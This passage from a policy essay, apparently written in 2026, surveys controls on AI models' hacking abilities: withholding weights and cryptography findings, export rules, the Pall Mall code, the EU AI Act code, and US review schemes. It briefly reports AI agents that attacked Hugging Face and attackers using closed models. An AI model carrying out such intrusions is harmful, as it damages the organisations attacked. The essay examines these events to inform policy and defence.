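A developer could try to remove a model's hacking abilities before publishing its weights. This would be difficult if Carlini and colleagues are right that these abilities follow from general progress in programming, because removing them might also make the model worse at writing ordinary software. Testing the model first and withholding the weights if it is too dangerous is more reliable, but this approach depends on every capable developer in every country doing the same.

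Downloadable models also protect defenders from mistakes made by other companies' filters. An investigator can give such a model stolen passwords or live malware without sending them to an outside company, and nobody can withdraw access to the model halfway through an investigation.

Controls on closed models therefore give defenders a few months, which are useful only if they repair their systems in that time. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged organisations to make defence against AI-enabled attacks "an immediate leadership priority" and to fix existing weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*, 2026).

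### Withholding a discovery: the cryptography findings of December 2026

A company can also withhold what its own researchers discover with a model. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. The researchers had been testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected methods and are withholding their techniques and the exact dates of the discoveries.

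They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have also restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Such a weakness is harder to fix than an ordinary software flaw. Maintainers can repair a faulty line of code, but a flaw in the mathematics affects every program that uses the method, even if the program is well written, so they all have to switch to another method. The companies recommend post-quantum cryptography, a newer group of methods meant to withstand future quantum computers, which they say does not share these weaknesses. They had expected to take several years to switch their own systems and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Publishing the details after the 90 days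 that maintainers normally get would leave much of the internet exposed.

The secrecy also caused alarm. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December three US agencies disclosed that AI companies had made the discoveries, and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. The two messages are compatible, since a slow migration may have to start well before the danger arrives, but many people found them alarming together. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly.

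*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes rumours that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Outsiders could not rule this out because neither the companies nor the government had explained whether the discoveries broke the affected cryptographic methods or only weakened the assumptions behind them. Anthropic had also recently published separate work on possible weaknesses in two post-quantum methods, the kind everyone was being told to adopt. The joint statement had to explain that the two sets of findings were unrelated.

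Anthropic has published such research when the danger was lower. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how researchers using Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected any system in use, so other cryptographers could study the work without putting anyone at risk.

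There is a strong case for withholding the December details while so many systems use the affected methods. But without them, organisations with limited money cannot tell which systems to replace first, and they have to trust two companies and a government that outsiders cannot check. The details may also not stay secret for long. Two laboratories found weaknesses within months of each other, and the companies point out that labs outside the United States are also doing research. They used this point to argue against limits on their work, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it may well be right.

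### Export controls on intrusion software

The oldest international rules on attack tools come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to put under export control. In December 2013 they added tools connected with "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a computer's defences to take data or run someone else's instructions. Their main concern was companies selling spyware to repressive governments.

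The controls apply to systems built to create, deliver or command intrusion software, and to the technical knowledge needed to develop it. A company that sells a spyware control server abroad may therefore need a licence. The controls do not cover the intrusion software itself, so a traveller with an infected phone does not need a licence.

Security researchers objected that explaining a new flaw to a foreign software maker might count as exporting controlled knowledge. In 2017 the participating countries exempted information shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The controls already excluded material that anyone can freely obtain. The United States had angered the security industry with its first draft rules in 2015 and did not issue new ones until 2021. The new rules include a further exception that allows most exports to most countries without a licence.

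The arrangement is not itself legally binding. Each participant applies the lists through its own laws, which bind its exporters. China is not a participant, but Russia is and can block changes to the lists, because they require every participant's agreement.

General-purpose AI models fit these rules poorly. The controls cover software specially designed for intrusions, and a model built for many kinds of tasks does not meet that description, even if it can write exploits. A specialised model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber might come closer to the definition. But a model that anyone can download would probably be exempt as freely available material, even if it were better at hacking than any product on the list.

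### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with the growing market in commercial hacking tools and services. In April 2025 it produced a code of practice for states, which more than 20 governments soon endorsed. The code covers how governments regulate the companies that sell these tools and how governments buy and use the tools themselves.

The code's four principles are accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. Governments that endorse it commit, among other things, to using hacking tools lawfully, controlling their export and choosing responsible suppliers. Its emphasis on precision resembles the National Cyber Force's principles. The code supplements existing obligations such as the law of armed conflict, and it accepts that hacking tools have legitimate uses, including security testing.

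The code is voluntary and has no penalties. The first governments to endorse it did not include China, Russia or Israel, where several leading spyware companies are based. Its larger limitation here is that it deals with buying and selling. An agency that buys an exploit from a specialist broker clearly falls within the code, but it could now ask a general-purpose model to write one. The only supplier to vet would then be an AI company that sells mostly to office workers and programmers. Criminals who use a downloaded model are outside the code.

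### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since August 2026.

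Under the code, signatories must assess every such model for four risks, one of which is cyber offence. This is the risk that the model could enable large, sophisticated attacks, for example by making it much easier for unskilled people to attack or by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities and the writing of exploits. Developers must decide beforehand how much risk they will accept, test the model, add safeguards where the risk is too high, and report to the EU's AI Office. They must also report serious incidents.

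The code does not prohibit any particular output. Each developer sets its own threshold, so two companies could test equally capable models and reach different decisions about releasing them. A company that publishes its model's weights still has these duties if the model is powerful enough. But the Commission can act much more easily against a company that does business in Europe than against copies of a model already circulating online.

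The act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and it excludes systems used solely for defence or national security. It might not cover an internal research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to release, even if a European company were among the victims. California is suing OpenAI over that kind of testing under older consumer and nuisance laws.

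### American steps in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing powerful models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) requires agencies to devise classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can choose those partners with officials.

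The order binds government agencies but not AI companies, and states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. That help might reach organisations that Anthropic did not select for Project Glasswing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department took a much harder line, ordering that a licence be required before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it took both models offline.

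*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown, calls the action unprecedented. The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It also treated use of the model over the internet as an export, although its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of remotely used software. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The Harvard Law Review asked in an essay on the case whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and receives a reply. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order overturned.

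After exempting some trusted American organisations, the department withdrew the licence requirement entirely. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. The pressure had meanwhile affected OpenAI, which initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

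Officials finished the details of the voluntary scheme in August but did not publish them, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The details were still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models the scheme covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The question of sharing matters to Britain's AISI, which tests American models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that large companies had read the rules, while officials had largely left out open-source developers.

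Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". This goes beyond the text of the order, but it is plausible because, after June, developers had good reason to think the government could take an uncooperative company's product off the market. Under a published law, companies would at least know what they had to do and could challenge a decision. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests secret but publishing the level of computing power or ability that triggers a review. It also describes bills in Congress that would require independent audits and incident reports.

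None of these steps controls a model developed and published abroad. The American government can delay the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, but it had no such power over Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Do the controls hurt defenders more than attackers?

More than 40 security specialists, led by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, signed a letter objecting to the June order. The letter said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The government had acted after a warning from Amazon. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cited people familiar with the warning, who said the concern was that Fable would write proofs of concept, which security teams use to understand and repair flaws. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who had seen Amazon's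 findings, said the prompts were meant to support defensive work.

The same complaint applies to everyday filters. Honest defenders give their real names, follow the terms and wait for approval, while attackers can lie, use a stolen account or download a model. Any control applied to both groups will therefore hinder honest defenders more, unless the company can tell them apart.

AI companies reply that verification does tell legitimate users and attackers apart, at least roughly. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, an account of blocked requests, security practitioner Helton compares verification to the identity checks banks must make before opening an account. These checks don't stop all money laundering, but they make it harder to do anonymously. Attackers also have reasons to prefer the strongest closed models, as GTG-1002's operators did,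 and a company that blocks or bans them pushes them towards weaker models.

This reply works best for large organisations, which can obtain approval before they need it. It is weaker for an independent researcher, who cannot apply to either company for the tiers that allow exploit development, and for a small firm that discovers an intrusion on a Saturday and has never heard of the schemes. Even Anthropic's two-day target would be too slow for that firm, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face spent about two and a half days inside its systems.
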